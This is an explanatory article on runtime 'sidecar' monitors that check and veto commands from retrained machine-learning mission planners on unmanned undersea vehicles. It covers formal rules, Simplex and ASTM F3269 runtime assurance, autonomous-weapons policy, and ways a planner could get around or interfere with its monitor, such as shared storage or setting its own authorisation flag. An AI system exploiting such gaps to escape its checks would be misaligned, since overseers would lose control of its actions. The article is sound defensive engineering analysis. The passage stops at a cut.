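# Sidecar governance containers for learned autonomy in unmanned vehicles

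## What is a sidecar governance container, and why would an unmanned vehicle need one?

A sidecar governance container is a software component that runs on an unmanned vehicle beside the program that plans the vehicle's mission. It checks that program's commands and blocks any that would break a fixed rule, such as a ban on entering a certain area. *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026) proposed the design under this name for unmanned undersea vehicles (UUVs). Michael Fasano, a US Navy submarine electronics officer, and Kevin Silva, a civilian engineer on the Navy's Virginia-class submarines, wrote it as a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

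For example, a UUV might leave a pier to map a stretch of seabed and have no contact with its operators for days. Since its last voyage, engineers have retrained the software that chooses its route, and in simulation the new version covers more ground on the same battery. On the third day the vehicle meets an unexpected current, and the software works out a new route. The shortest one crosses an area around an undersea cable that the vehicle is not permitted to enter. The new version might choose that route, even though the old one never chose one like it in testing. Because no operator can intervene, the vehicle must already have something on board that can stop it.

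### The planner and its retraining

The mission planner chooses routes, tasks and responses to events. Separate control software takes a destination and a depth from the planner and works out the rudder angle and motor speed needed to get the vehicle there. Fasano and Silva use the term mission autonomy for the ability to plan, select and carry out actions towards an assigned objective, within defined constraints and without continuous human control. Mission autonomy software that relies on machine learning might recognise mines, classify sonar contacts, adapt a search pattern during the search or plot a path for a seabed survey.

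An older kind of planner follows rules written by a programmer. A learned planner gets its behaviour from training. Engineers run a model with many adjustable values on recorded data or simulated missions, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the results score well. Retraining, done here ashore between voyages, repeats the procedure with new data and produces a new version of the planner. That version may be better on average and still behave differently in a situation nobody meant to change, because training adjusts the model as a whole and it has no separate line of code for keeping away from the cable.

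The US Navy plans to update its unmanned platforms frequently. According to Seapower's *Navy Implements New Process to Standardize Development of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, the Navy wants the platforms to be upgradeable from the first day and has adopted a "software factory" approach, in which developers write, test and certify autonomy software in quick succession.

Each update raises a problem for the safety case, the structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the survey vehicle, the argument might include the claim that it will stay out of restricted areas, supported by a hazard analysis, thousands of simulated missions and a series of sea trials. The simulations and trials all used one version of the planner, and after retraining that version is no longer on board. Fasano and Silva observe that traditional safety certification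 assumes static behaviour and a fixed configuration, which a regularly retrained planner does not have.

Runtime monitoring offers another source of evidence. A monitor is a program that checks another program's outputs against a stated limit while that program runs. It needs only the planner's route and the limit, not an explanation of how the planner chose the route. If the monitor can also override the planner, engineers call the arrangement runtime assurance. When the monitor refuses a command, a simpler behaviour called the fallback takes over, such as holding position or surfacing. The safety case can then rest on the claim that the monitor will stop a forbidden command from any version of the planner. For that claim to hold, the monitor must be correct and every command must pass through it. The monitor also needs the vehicle's position, which is often uncertain under water.

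### Containers and the sidecar pattern

The first half of the name comes from cloud computing, where companies run their software on shared servers. A container is a packaged program that runs with its own files and resource limits but shares the operating-system kernel with the other containers on the machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system and allocates memory, processor time and access to devices. Because the package includes the other software the program depends on, an operator can install, start or replace it as one unit.

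An early account of sidecars is *The Distributed System ToolKit* (2015), a blog post from Kubernetes, an open-source project that makes software for running groups of containers. A workshop paper from Google, *Design Patterns for Container-based Distributed Systems* (Burns and Oppenheimer, 2016), explains the idea more fully. In its main example, a web server in the main container answers requests and writes its logs to the local disk. A log saver in a second container, the sidecar, collects the logs and sends them to storage elsewhere. Nobody has to alter the web server to add the log saver, and the same log saver will work beside any other program that writes logs.

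Most of the advantages that Burns and Oppenheimer list would also apply to a vehicle. Two teams can build the containers separately and test them apart or together. Operators can give each container its own share of the processor, so that a busy sidecar does not slow the main program. They can also upgrade or roll back one container without changing the other, but Burns and Oppenheimer warn that testers then have to consider every combination of versions that might run together. A fleet using four versions of the planner and three versions of the rules would have twelve pairs to consider.

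Burns and Oppenheimer list graceful degradation as another advantage, since the web server keeps serving if the log saver fails. On a vehicle this becomes a hazard, because if a governance sidecar fails and the planner keeps issuing commands that the vehicle obeys, nothing is left to enforce the vehicle's rules. Kubernetes' current documentation, *Sidecar Containers*, defines a sidecar as a container that operators can stop and restart without affecting the main one, and that shares the main container's network and storage. Both properties suit a log saver, but with a governance sidecar, a restart could open a gap in enforcement, and shared storage could let the main container interfere with it. Fasano and Silva discuss neither risk.

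A log saver also cannot block anything. The governance container is more like the pattern that Burns and Oppenheimer call the ambassador, a container that handles communication between the main program and the outside. In their example, an application sends its requests to what looks like a single data store on the same machine, and the ambassador forwards each one to the right server among many. A component in that position could also block a request.

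Cloud operators already use sidecars in this way. *Attribute-based Access Control for Microservices-based Applications Using a Service Mesh* (Chandramouli, Butcher and Chetal, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes placing a sidecar next to every application to intercept its traffic and enforce the organisation's rules on who may do what. Security staff can change the rules without reinstalling the applications, and a central team can set them for the whole organisation. The enforcement code must be verifiable and must check every request. The paper compares this with a security kernel, the small trusted core of a computer system that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. On a UUV, the equivalent requirement is the no-bypass condition, which means the planner can reach the actuators (the motors, rudders and other devices that act on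 the world) only through the sidecar's check.

### The proposal

Fasano and Silva put the planner in one container and the rules in another, with the vehicle and its control system outside both. They divide the requirements the same way, into positive requirements that state what the system shall do (such as detect a certain kind of object with a certain probability) and negative requirements that state what it shall not do.

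| Part of the vehicle | Task | Requirements | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's container | Plans the mission, decides and acts while communications are down | Mostly positive | New version after each retraining |
| Sidecar | Monitors the planner's decisions and prevents forbidden actions | Negative | Stays the same when the planner changes; rules have their own updates |
| Vehicle and control system | Moves the vehicle and runs its equipment | Conventional engineering requirements | No redesign for a new planner, provided the interfaces hold |

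Their examples of negative requirements include bans on entering restricted areas, limits on what the vehicle may do near sensitive infrastructure and on its authority to engage a target, and conditions under which it must abandon the mission, such as failing sensors. Each requirement should trace to a specific hazard, legal constraint or ethical consideration, so that a reviewer can see why it exists. The sidecar holds these requirements as executable logic that stays the same when engineers retrain the planner. A negative requirement in this form is called an invariant constraint.

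Fasano and Silva call the constraints a stable baseline, but they also want programmes to manage negative requirements as "dynamic life-cycle artifacts", and they see an advantage in engineers being able to update the sidecar separately. These positions are consistent if "invariant" means that retraining the planner does not change the rules, though the rules may still change when the law, the mission or the map does.

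On the survey voyage, the design would work roughly like this. The planner issues the route across the cable area. The sidecar compares the route with the boundary in its stored rules, finds that the route crosses it, and withholds the command from the control system. The vehicle then falls back on some safe behaviour, or the planner tries another route. Fasano and Silva expect testers to define the conditions in which the vehicle must abort, return to a safe state or refuse an action, but they do not describe how it would move from one to another. They also do not explicitly state the no-bypass condition, although the sidecar could not prevent actions without it.

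They suggest that the Navy buy the sidecar under a separate line of the contract or from a different company, because a contractor whose payment depends on mission performance has a reason to loosen any rule that reduces it. Ideally, an independent authority would develop or certify the sidecar. The programme manager would certify that the constraints satisfy safety requirements and legal policy, while testers would measure the planner's performance separately.

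This independence is organisational. Fasano and Silva state that it "does not imply a separate physical system", so the two containers may well run on one computer with one kernel and one power supply. Separate contracts can stop a commercial incentive from influencing the rules, but a fault in the shared kernel could still affect the sidecar. A safety case would have to address that risk by other means.

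In their thesis, Fasano and Silva propose that the sidecar encode rules of engagement, legal restrictions and ethical boundaries as well as safety limits, and they describe the result as "delegated human judgment". They connect it to the US defence department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The people who write and approve the constraints exercise that judgment before the voyage, for situations they can only partly foresee. Judging in advance suits a boundary on a chart far better than a rule whose application depends on an unfamiliar vessel's intentions.

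### Reasons for a separate component

Light and electronic signals fade quickly in sea water. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, note that undersea vehicles therefore exchange data slowly and over short distances unless a wire connects them. Sound is the usual alternative, but Fasano and Silva describe acoustic links as intermittent, low in bandwidth and vulnerable to interference by an adversary. Satellite links do not reach a vehicle at depth. On the surface or in the air, an operator might see a bad route and veto it, but under water the vehicle has to do this itself. That is a good reason to have some check on board, though a few lines of code inside the planner would work just as well.

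Machine learning strengthens the case for a container. A learned planner's behaviour depends on its training data and the circumstances it meets, so engineers cannot write down everything it will do or test every situation. Fasano and Silva conclude that a programme should instead set bounds on the behaviour and verify those bounds, citing Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's work on verifying AI systems. A bound such as "never enter this area" takes one sentence to state, while a complete description of a good survey route in all conditions may not exist.

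Verifying a bound still takes a lot of work. Testers have to produce evidence that something does not happen across a wide range of conditions, and Fasano and Silva accept that this requires stress tests, deliberate faults and much simulation. A bound also doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will complete its mission, since a UUV that never leaves the pier would comply with every rule about restricted areas.

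The most direct argument for a separate component is that the planner and its rules change at different rates. Engineers may want to retrain the planner after every voyage, while a rule about undersea cables might stay the same for years. If the rule is part of the planner, each retraining could change it, so the lawyer or safety officer who approved it has to review it again. Keeping the rule in a component that retraining does not touch preserves the approved text. Fasano and Silva want each part to develop at its own pace, with the constraints open to audit throughout. They also worry that if rules exist only in a supplier's proprietary code, the government could lose sight of them when it changes suppliers.

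Even with the sidecar separate from the planner, Fasano and Silva require a new assessment against the full set of negative requirements every time the planner changes. This is slightly at odds with their statement that the sidecar simplifies certification. If the sidecar stops forbidden commands whatever their source, the repeated assessment should only need to cover how a new planner could interfere with the sidecar, for instance by sending commands in a form that the check was not built for. If the assessment has to cover all of the planner's behaviour, the sidecar saves less work. Fasano and Silva do not settle how much of the assessment a programme would have to repeat.

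They also expect the sidecar to increase trust. A commander deciding whether to send the vehicle out could look at a list of things it will not do, with test results for each, without needing to understand the model inside the planner. The list would also have to include how reliably the sidecar enforces each item, which someone can only determine by building a sidecar and measuring it.

### The standing of the thesis

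Fasano and Silva's work is a master's thesis in acquisition management, the part of the defence department's business that deals with buying and developing equipment. The school's repository gives its issue date as 23 June 2026, and the title page carries the usual disclaimer that the views are not official policy. Fasano and Silva reviewed unclassified reports, policy documents and published cases, and used them to develop a framework for programme managers. The thesis contains no software design, prototype or measurements. It also doesn't give an engineer who wanted to build the sidecar a command format, a rule language or a limit on how long a check may take.

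Throughout its sixth chapter, Fasano and Silva use the notional example of a medium to large UUV for intelligence and surveillance. It leaves from a pier, stays out for long periods, maps the seabed, listens for sounds and places or tends sensors. They list outcomes that its owners would not accept, including entering restricted areas, passing too close to undersea infrastructure and continuing with degraded sensors. They then describe how the programme would turn these into requirements, assign them to the sidecar and plan tests. The exercise shows that the paperwork could fit existing procurement rules. The framework is still conceptual and has not been validated empirically, and any conclusions about reduced risk are inferential, as Fasano and Silva acknowledge in their list of limitations. That description is more accurate than their claim at the start of the chapter that the exercise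 shows the framework to be "operationally grounded rather than conceptual".

In an opening note, they disclose that they used ChatGPT to improve the text's organisation and wording and, in limited cases, to draft passages that they then revised. They state that the research and the framework are their own. Fasano and Silva's poster for the project leaves two large tasks to future research: applying the framework to active defence programmes, and developing numerical measures of how well negative requirements work. Until someone does this work, there are no figures for how often such a sidecar would let through a command it should have refused (a false admission) or block an acceptable one (a false refusal).

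The name is new, but engineers have long used simple, trusted monitors to oversee complex components they do not trust. Fasano and Silva compare their design with safety architectures in aviation and nuclear systems, where independent monitors enforce fixed limits, and they cite earlier work on run-time ethics checking for unmanned vehicles. Their reference list omits Burns and Oppenheimer, as well as two close engineering precedents: the Simplex architecture, which backs up an advanced controller with a simple, well-verified one, and ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. That older work contains much of the technical detail the thesis lacks.

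## How does a prohibition become a rule that software can check, and who decides it?

Fasano and Silva derive negative requirements from hazard analysis, mission analysis, legal review and ethical assessment, using documents such as cybersecurity threat assessments and rules of engagement. They want each requirement worded so that it does not depend on one supplier's design, and recorded in the programme's baseline, a list that nobody can change without approval. An example is "the vehicle shall not enter a restricted area without authorisation". Although a lawyer can approve that wording, someone must decide which measurements count as entering before software can check it.

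### From a hazard to a test case

Analysts turn a hazard or a legal limit into a negative requirement, which states what the vehicle must not do. Engineers restate the requirement as a condition on signals, which are named values the sidecar can read, such as estimated position or the time. They then set a threshold, specify how the vehicle responds at that threshold, and write test cases to expose mistakes. The table applies these steps to the four kinds of prohibition in the thesis. Fasano and Silva give no signals or numbers, so those in the table are only illustrative.

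| Step | Restricted area | Seabed infrastructure | Degraded sensors | Engagement authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard or legal limit | Entry breaks a law or an order | Vehicle strikes or snags a cable | Vehicle no longer knows where it is | Vehicle uses force that no commander authorised |
| Negative requirement | Shall not enter without authorisation | Shall not pass unsafely close to a cable or pipeline | Shall not continue the mission with unreliable navigation | Shall not engage beyond the authority given |
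| Signals | Estimated position, stored boundary, authorisation | Estimated position, charted line of the cable | Navigation system's estimate of its own error | Target type, position, time, operator's permission |
| Threshold | 500 m from the boundary | 150 m from the charted line | Error above 200 m for 60 seconds | Anything outside the listed types, area and hours |
| Response | Refuse the route | Refuse the route | Abandon the mission and surface for a satellite fix | Refuse, or end the engagement |
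| Test case | Two routes, passing 490 m and 510 m from the boundary | A cable that lies 50 m from its charted position | An error that rises slowly past 200 m | A listed target one minute after permission expires |

The paired routes in the restricted-area test catch both kinds of error. The sidecar makes a false admission if it passes the route at 490 metres, and a false refusal if it blocks the one at 510 metres.

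The restricted-area rule is the easiest to write formally. Engineers can use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at every moment or happen within a certain time:

**G** ( ¬A → d(p, R) > 500 m )

G means "at every moment of the voyage". A is true while the vehicle has a valid authorisation to enter, and ¬A means it has none. The arrow means "if ... then". R is the restricted area as stored on board, p is the vehicle's estimated position, and d(p, R) is the distance from that position to the nearest point of the area, which is zero once the vehicle is inside. Together, these mean that the vehicle must stay more than 500 metres from the restricted area whenever it has no valid authorisation to enter. The 500 metres allows for navigation error and the distance the vehicle needs to turn.

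Writing the formula raises questions that the sentence left open. The formula forbids being inside or near the area, whereas the sentence forbids entering it. If an authorisation expires at noon and the vehicle is still in the area a minute later, it breaks the formula even though it entered lawfully. Whoever issued the restriction has to decide whether the vehicle should have left by noon. The formula also treats the area as a flat shape, so it bans passing 300 metres above a cable as strictly as touching it, which the lawyer may not have intended.

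People ashore have to set A, which records whether the vehicle is authorised, through a channel that the planner cannot write to. If the planner could mark the vehicle as authorised, the rule would prohibit nothing.

The formula states what must always be true, but not what the vehicle should do when the planner proposes a forbidden route. Engineers have to write that response separately, and it can have several levels. *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021) presents the design of a separate "resilience module" for an underwater vehicle that gives tours. The module validates the tour plan, monitors the tour, and responds to problems with warnings and minor corrections. As a last resort, it permanently overrides the vehicle's autonomy. Someone has to set a threshold for each level, so a graded response requires more decisions than a simple refusal.

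### What charts and sensors have to supply

Engineers have to replace the word "unsafely" in the infrastructure requirement with a distance. That distance depends on the object, since a vehicle can safely pass closer to a buried cable than to a pipeline valve standing above the seabed. The sidecar therefore needs a chart that records each object's type as well as its position, and preferably its height above the seabed.

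The sidecar also needs the chart's margin of error. If the safe clearance is 100 metres and the cable could lie 50 metres from its charted line, the vehicle must stay 150 metres from the line. A cable laid after the chart's last update does not appear on it, and owners of military or commercial equipment may keep its position secret. The sidecar would let the vehicle pass directly over an uncharted cable, even if the rule and the code were correct. To prevent this kind of false admission, someone has to be responsible for the chart data and for loading the right edition before each voyage.

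A fixed minimum distance can also rule out the mission. Fasano and Silva list inspecting undersea infrastructure as one of the roles of UUVs, and a vehicle cannot inspect a pipeline from 150 metres away. The requirement would need an exception that names the pipeline and the inspection hours, and perhaps sets a smaller minimum distance. People ashore would have to authorise the exception, for the same reason they have to control A.

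The sidecar can keep a vehicle out of an area by withholding a command, but withholding commands does not stop a vehicle that is already under way. A rule that the vehicle "shall not continue" with degraded sensors in effect requires it to do something else, so the sidecar must be able to start the fallback itself. The illustrative rule waits until the position error has stayed above 200 metres for 60 seconds, so that one bad reading does not end a week-long voyage. A longer wait would cause fewer needless aborts, but the vehicle would travel further without a reliable position.

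This rule also depends on an instrument reporting its own failure. A navigation system can drift a long way while its error estimate stays small. Engineers can check the estimated position against an independent source, such as by comparing measured water depth with charted depth, but this helps little over a flat seabed. Fasano and Silva add that negative requirements can limit the damage from a compromised sensor when programmes combine them with cybersecurity analysis. The sidecar would also need a second source of information to do this.

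### Engagement authority and legal judgement

Some limits on engagement are as easy to check as a boundary. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. A programmer could implement this as a time limit, a boundary and a set response if the weapon would exceed either.

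The same applies to a list of permitted targets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes a definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Although the sidecar can check whether a target is on the operator's list, it cannot easily check whether the object in front of the vehicle is the one the operator had in mind.

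Other limits contain legal terms that no instrument measures. Rules of engagement may permit force against a vessel that shows hostile intent. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and it protects people who have surrendered or been shipwrecked. Engineers could train a model to score each vessel for hostile intent and have the sidecar compare the score with a threshold, but the judgement would then depend on another learned model with the same weaknesses as the planner.

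A cruder rule that stands in for the prohibition is easier to verify. For example, the sidecar might refuse every engagement unless an operator has confirmed the target in the last ten minutes. This would block some lawful attacks, and it could still allow an unlawful one if a lifeboat drifted close to the target after the confirmation. A lawyer would have to accept both differences from the law in writing, because the code enforces only the cruder rule.

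Brutzman, a researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, has worked on these questions for years. Fasano and Silva take the sidecar's main function from a 2013 paper he wrote with colleagues on run-time ethics checking, meaning checks made during a mission. They also credit the paper with showing that such enforcement relies on clearly stated constraints that limit the vehicle as it approaches a boundary.

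*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) formalised whole mission orders. Raytheon, the weapons manufacturer that employs Wu, paid for the work. The method is the Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them so that software can draw conclusions and find contradictions. The team first writes the orders in a form that people can understand and machines can read. Software then tests the orders for logical coherence, using standards developed for data on the web. Finally, the team assesses in simulation whether a vehicle could execute the orders, and repeats the process until the orders are ready.

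Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four naval scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, an unmanned vehicle helps recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. In the next, it finds and tracks a drifting lifeboat. The last two involve lethal force. In one, pirates try to seize a merchant ship, and in the other, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals.

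The hospital ship scenario shows how a rule based on signals can fail. In both versions, an adversary falsifies warship signals. In the first, the defenders respond immediately with a swarm of robots and mistakenly attack friendly or neutral shipping, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. In the second, deliberate tactics and ethical constraints prevent the automatic counterattack. A rule that allowed attacks on any source of warship signals would have permitted force in both versions.

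A four-level scale drawn from the scenarios qualifies unmanned systems much as a navy qualifies its sailors. It runs from lifesaving under close coordination with a commander to the use of force against an enemy who practises deception. At the highest level, a human must confirm the target's classification, and the system needs authorisation before using lethal force. A UUV with no communications cannot meet these conditions, so a sidecar that followed the scale would have to block the engagement.

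Brutzman and colleagues test the orders. If a set of orders is coherent and runs in simulation, the software can find no contradiction in them and the vehicle can carry them out. They conclude that human control over long distances and periods is possible with well-defined orders and secure data. Checking the orders cannot establish whether a vehicle at sea would recognise the hospital ship, because that also depends on its sensors and classifiers.

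### When two rules conflict

Each rule in the table may be sensible alone and still conflict with another. Suppose the vehicle must surface within ten minutes of a navigation failure, and must not surface in a shipping lane, where a ship could hit it. If navigation fails in the middle of a lane five nautical miles wide, the vehicle needs 50 minutes at three knots to reach the edge, so it cannot obey both rules.

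Engineers can settle the conflict by ranking the rules. They might put rules that protect other people first, then rules that protect the vehicle, then rules that protect the mission. The sidecar discards every response that would break the highest rule and applies the next rule to those that remain. In the shipping lane, this ranking prevents the vehicle from surfacing immediately. It stays submerged, steers by compass toward the edge of the lane, and surfaces 40 minutes after its deadline.

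The ranking has to suit more than one kind of failure. If the fault is a leak, 50 minutes may be too long and the owner may lose the vehicle. That loss is acceptable if the safety of ships comes first, but an owner with secret equipment on board might want a different order. Sometimes every available response may break the highest rule, so the designers have to specify a last resort, such as settling on the seabed, or the sidecar will have no permitted action.

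Another method is to write the exception into the rule, as in "surface within ten minutes of a navigation failure, unless in a shipping lane; in that case, leave the lane first". This is easier for a commander to read, but the exceptions accumulate. Twenty rules make 190 pairs, and someone has to check each pair for conflicts, then look for conflicts that appear only when three rules apply together.

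Software can do much of this search before the voyage by looking for situations in which the rules forbid every response. The coherence test in the Mission Execution Ontology is a check of this general kind, but it can find only conflicts that follow from what the engineers have written down. It would miss the conflict between the two surfacing rules, for example, unless the model also included the width of the lane and the speed of the vehicle.

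### Who sets the limits

Ranking merchant ships above the Navy's own vehicle is a policy decision, and so is the 60-second wait before an abort. If nobody in authority makes these decisions, a programmer will make them while writing the code. Fasano and Silva make systems engineers responsible for implementing the constraints and the programme manager responsible for accepting risk. A programme would need to apply that division to individual thresholds, with a named person approving each one.

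The separate contract they propose for the sidecar removes one reason to relax the limits, but it can create an incentive to make them too strict. A contractor who is blamed for every false admission but not for false refusals will choose wide margins and short waits. The vehicle would abort often, and its operators would look for ways to switch the sidecar off. The contract should therefore limit false refusals too.

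The programme manager's role weakens the independence further. Fasano and Silva compare their arrangement with weapon system safety, where independent authorities validate hazard controls separately from performance. In their proposal, however, the programme manager who certifies the constraints must also meet the vehicle's cost, schedule and performance targets, and so is under the pressure that they wanted to keep away from the rules. Their preferred alternative, in which an independent authority develops or certifies the sidecar, avoids this problem if the authority can refuse and the programme manager cannot overrule it.

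A Pentagon instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A developer may therefore use a language model to turn a negative requirement into code, as long as a person approves the result. To review the code properly, that person needs to compare it with the approved requirement, including its thresholds and exceptions.

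### Directive 3000.09

Armed vehicles need approval from well above the programme manager. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons dates from November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

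Fasano and Silva misquote this passage by adding "and autonomous decision-making", which is not in the directive's policy statement. The addition would extend the requirement to almost anything a planner does, including choosing a survey route. The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so the directive does not cover the seabed survey vehicle. Fasano and Silva can still recommend the same principle for such a vehicle, but they cannot cite the directive as requiring it.

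The directive generally requires two senior reviews for an armed UUV that selects and engages targets by itself. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles.

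Retraining can trigger the reviews again. A modified weapon needs new approval before development and before fielding if its algorithms differ so much from the approved ones that it falls outside the original approval. An unchanged sidecar might help a programme argue that a retrained planner is still within the approval, but it would not be enough on its own, because the comparison covers the weapon's algorithms and missions as well as its limits.

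The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September 2026. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about the risks of a rapid update, and asked how the department would mitigate them if the revision shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. A programme that derives constraints from the directive should record which version it used, because with yearly reviews the directive could change more often than the planner's interfaces.

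### Whether an encoded rule is human judgement

One objection to Fasano and Silva's phrase "delegated human judgment" is that the sidecar only compares values with thresholds, which is not judgment. A person judging whether to use force considers the situation at the time, including facts nobody anticipated, and can decide that a rule does not fit. Brutzman and colleagues support encoding orders but hold that algorithms cannot replace human responsibility.

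Supporters can reply that people exercise judgement when they set the limits. A commander who permits engagement only in one area, on one day and against one type of target has made a real decision, and the sidecar carries it out after contact is lost. The directive gives this view some support, since under it weapons should keep to limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot keep to those limits should stop or ask an operator, though a UUV at depth can usually only stop.

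The directive does not settle the dispute, because it leaves "appropriate levels" undefined. The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 revision again did not clarify the term. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, but accepts that its language recognises the value of human judgement. A programme could therefore claim that a sidecar meets the standard, and a critic could deny it, without either contradicting the directive.

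The directive names commanders and operators as the people whose judgement counts, whereas contractors, engineers and a programme manager write and certify the sidecar. Their limits may be good, but they are not the commander's decision about a particular voyage. The reply is stronger if the commander reviews the areas, hours and permitted targets before launch, can tighten them, and signs for the final limits.

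Even then, the sidecar can only veto. It can stop the planner from attacking outside the area that people have permitted, but inside that area the learned planner still chooses whether and when to attack. This hardly matters for a survey route, because any route that avoids the cable is acceptable. But a lethal attack can satisfy every encoded limit and still be one that a commander on the scene would have called off.

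Pentagon statements in 2026 differ on the human role in AI decisions. A revised targeting doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. But an official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. No human can monitor a submerged vehicle that is out of contact or take part in its decisions. If the official's statement is binding, the only engagement rule such a vehicle needs is a complete ban until contact returns, which a sidecar can check without interpreting legal terms.

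## How does the sidecar check a command and stop a forbidden one?

Fasano and Silva describe the sidecar's work as "runtime monitoring and policy enforcement", but they leave out the steps between the planner's command and the vehicle's response. Aviation engineers have worked out most of those steps, because autopilots that contain machine learning raise the same problem. Their methods need some changes for a UUV, which moves slowly but often has only a rough estimate of its position.

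### Simplex and ASTM F3269

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the basic arrangement in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His Simplex architecture has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

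*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item, and they set a time limit. When it finishes, a short check tests whether the items are in order. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

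A route is harder to check than a sorted list, because no quick test can establish that it is the right one. Sha argues that the system can safely carry out a command of unknown quality if the simple controller could still recover afterwards. His decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a simpler one derived from the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

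ASTM International, a standards organisation, built a standard for unmanned aircraft on the same idea. It published the first edition in 2017 as the *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*. The current edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It uses the term complex function for the unverified part, which on the UUV is the planner, and surrounds it with four verified components:

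- The input manager checks incoming data for consistency and passes on only what the other components can trust.
- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour by the complex function or by the vehicle as a whole, and selects who should be in control.
- The switch passes exactly one source of commands to the vehicle.
- The recovery function keeps the vehicle in a safe state. On the UUV, this is the fallback.

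ASTM lets designers spread these components across hardware and software. On a UUV, the sidecar could contain the input manager, the monitor and the switch, while the fallback ran in the control system. Wherever they run, the components need careful verification. In *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the revision, working group members Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the components must meet the level of assurance that the complex function itself would have needed. If a route-planning error could sink a ship, the sidecar must meet the standard for software that could sink a ship. The sidecar still takes less work to verify than the planner would, because it is much smaller.

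### From command to prediction

On the survey voyage, the planner works out a route across the cable area and sends it as a list of waypoints. The list has to go through the sidecar because the control system accepts routes only from the sidecar, provided that engineers have closed every way around it.

The sidecar first checks the command's format. Each waypoint should have a latitude, longitude, depth and speed within the vehicle's limits, and the message should have a recent time stamp. The planner and the sidecar must also use the same units. If the planner sends a depth of 100 feet and the sidecar reads it as 100 metres, the sidecar will check a route about 70 metres deeper than the one the vehicle follows. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every interface to a learned component specify its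 units, coordinate system and uncertainty, and how long its data remain valid.

If a value is missing, the sidecar should refuse the route rather than fill in a likely value, because it would then be checking a route that the planner did not send. The format check also protects the sidecar, since a malformed message could crash it. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the ASTM working group was still discussing whether the complex function's output should pass through the input manager before reaching the monitor and the switch.

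Next the sidecar reads the state of the vehicle, including its position, depth, speed and battery charge, and the navigation system's estimate of its own error. The input manager can compare measurements that should agree. If the speed sensor reads 2 m/s, the vehicle should cover 120 metres in a minute, so if the estimated position has moved 600 metres in that time, at least one of the measurements is wrong. Zheng and colleagues want components to report an "unknown" or degraded status in such cases. The sidecar should then refuse any route that depends on the missing value, because without a position it cannot confirm that the vehicle is outside the restricted area.

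The sidecar then predicts where the route would take the vehicle, which can stray from the straight lines between waypoints because it swings wide on turns and currents push it sideways. One method, reachability analysis, calculates every position the vehicle could reach given the uncertainties. These positions form a corridor around the planned route, and the route fails the check if the corridor touches the restricted area.

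*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews this method and its drawbacks. Each step of the calculation has to enclose a curved region in a simpler, slightly larger shape. The excess accumulates, so the corridor becomes wider than the real range of positions and the monitor intervenes too early. Accurate versions may also take too long to run on a small on-board computer. A UUV travelling at 2 m/s allows more time for the calculation than an aircraft, but its routes last for hours, so the excess has longer to build up.

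Finally, the sidecar checks the corridor against every rule. One violation is enough to refuse the route, but the sidecar should still check the remaining rules, because the right response may depend on which ones the route would break. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a NASA presentation on autonomous aircraft, Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one complex one, partly because simple monitors are easier to verify. If two monitors call for different manoeuvres, their system acts on the one with the more serious consequence. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise require the safety monitor to send the switch a single, unambiguous choice.

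### The admission test

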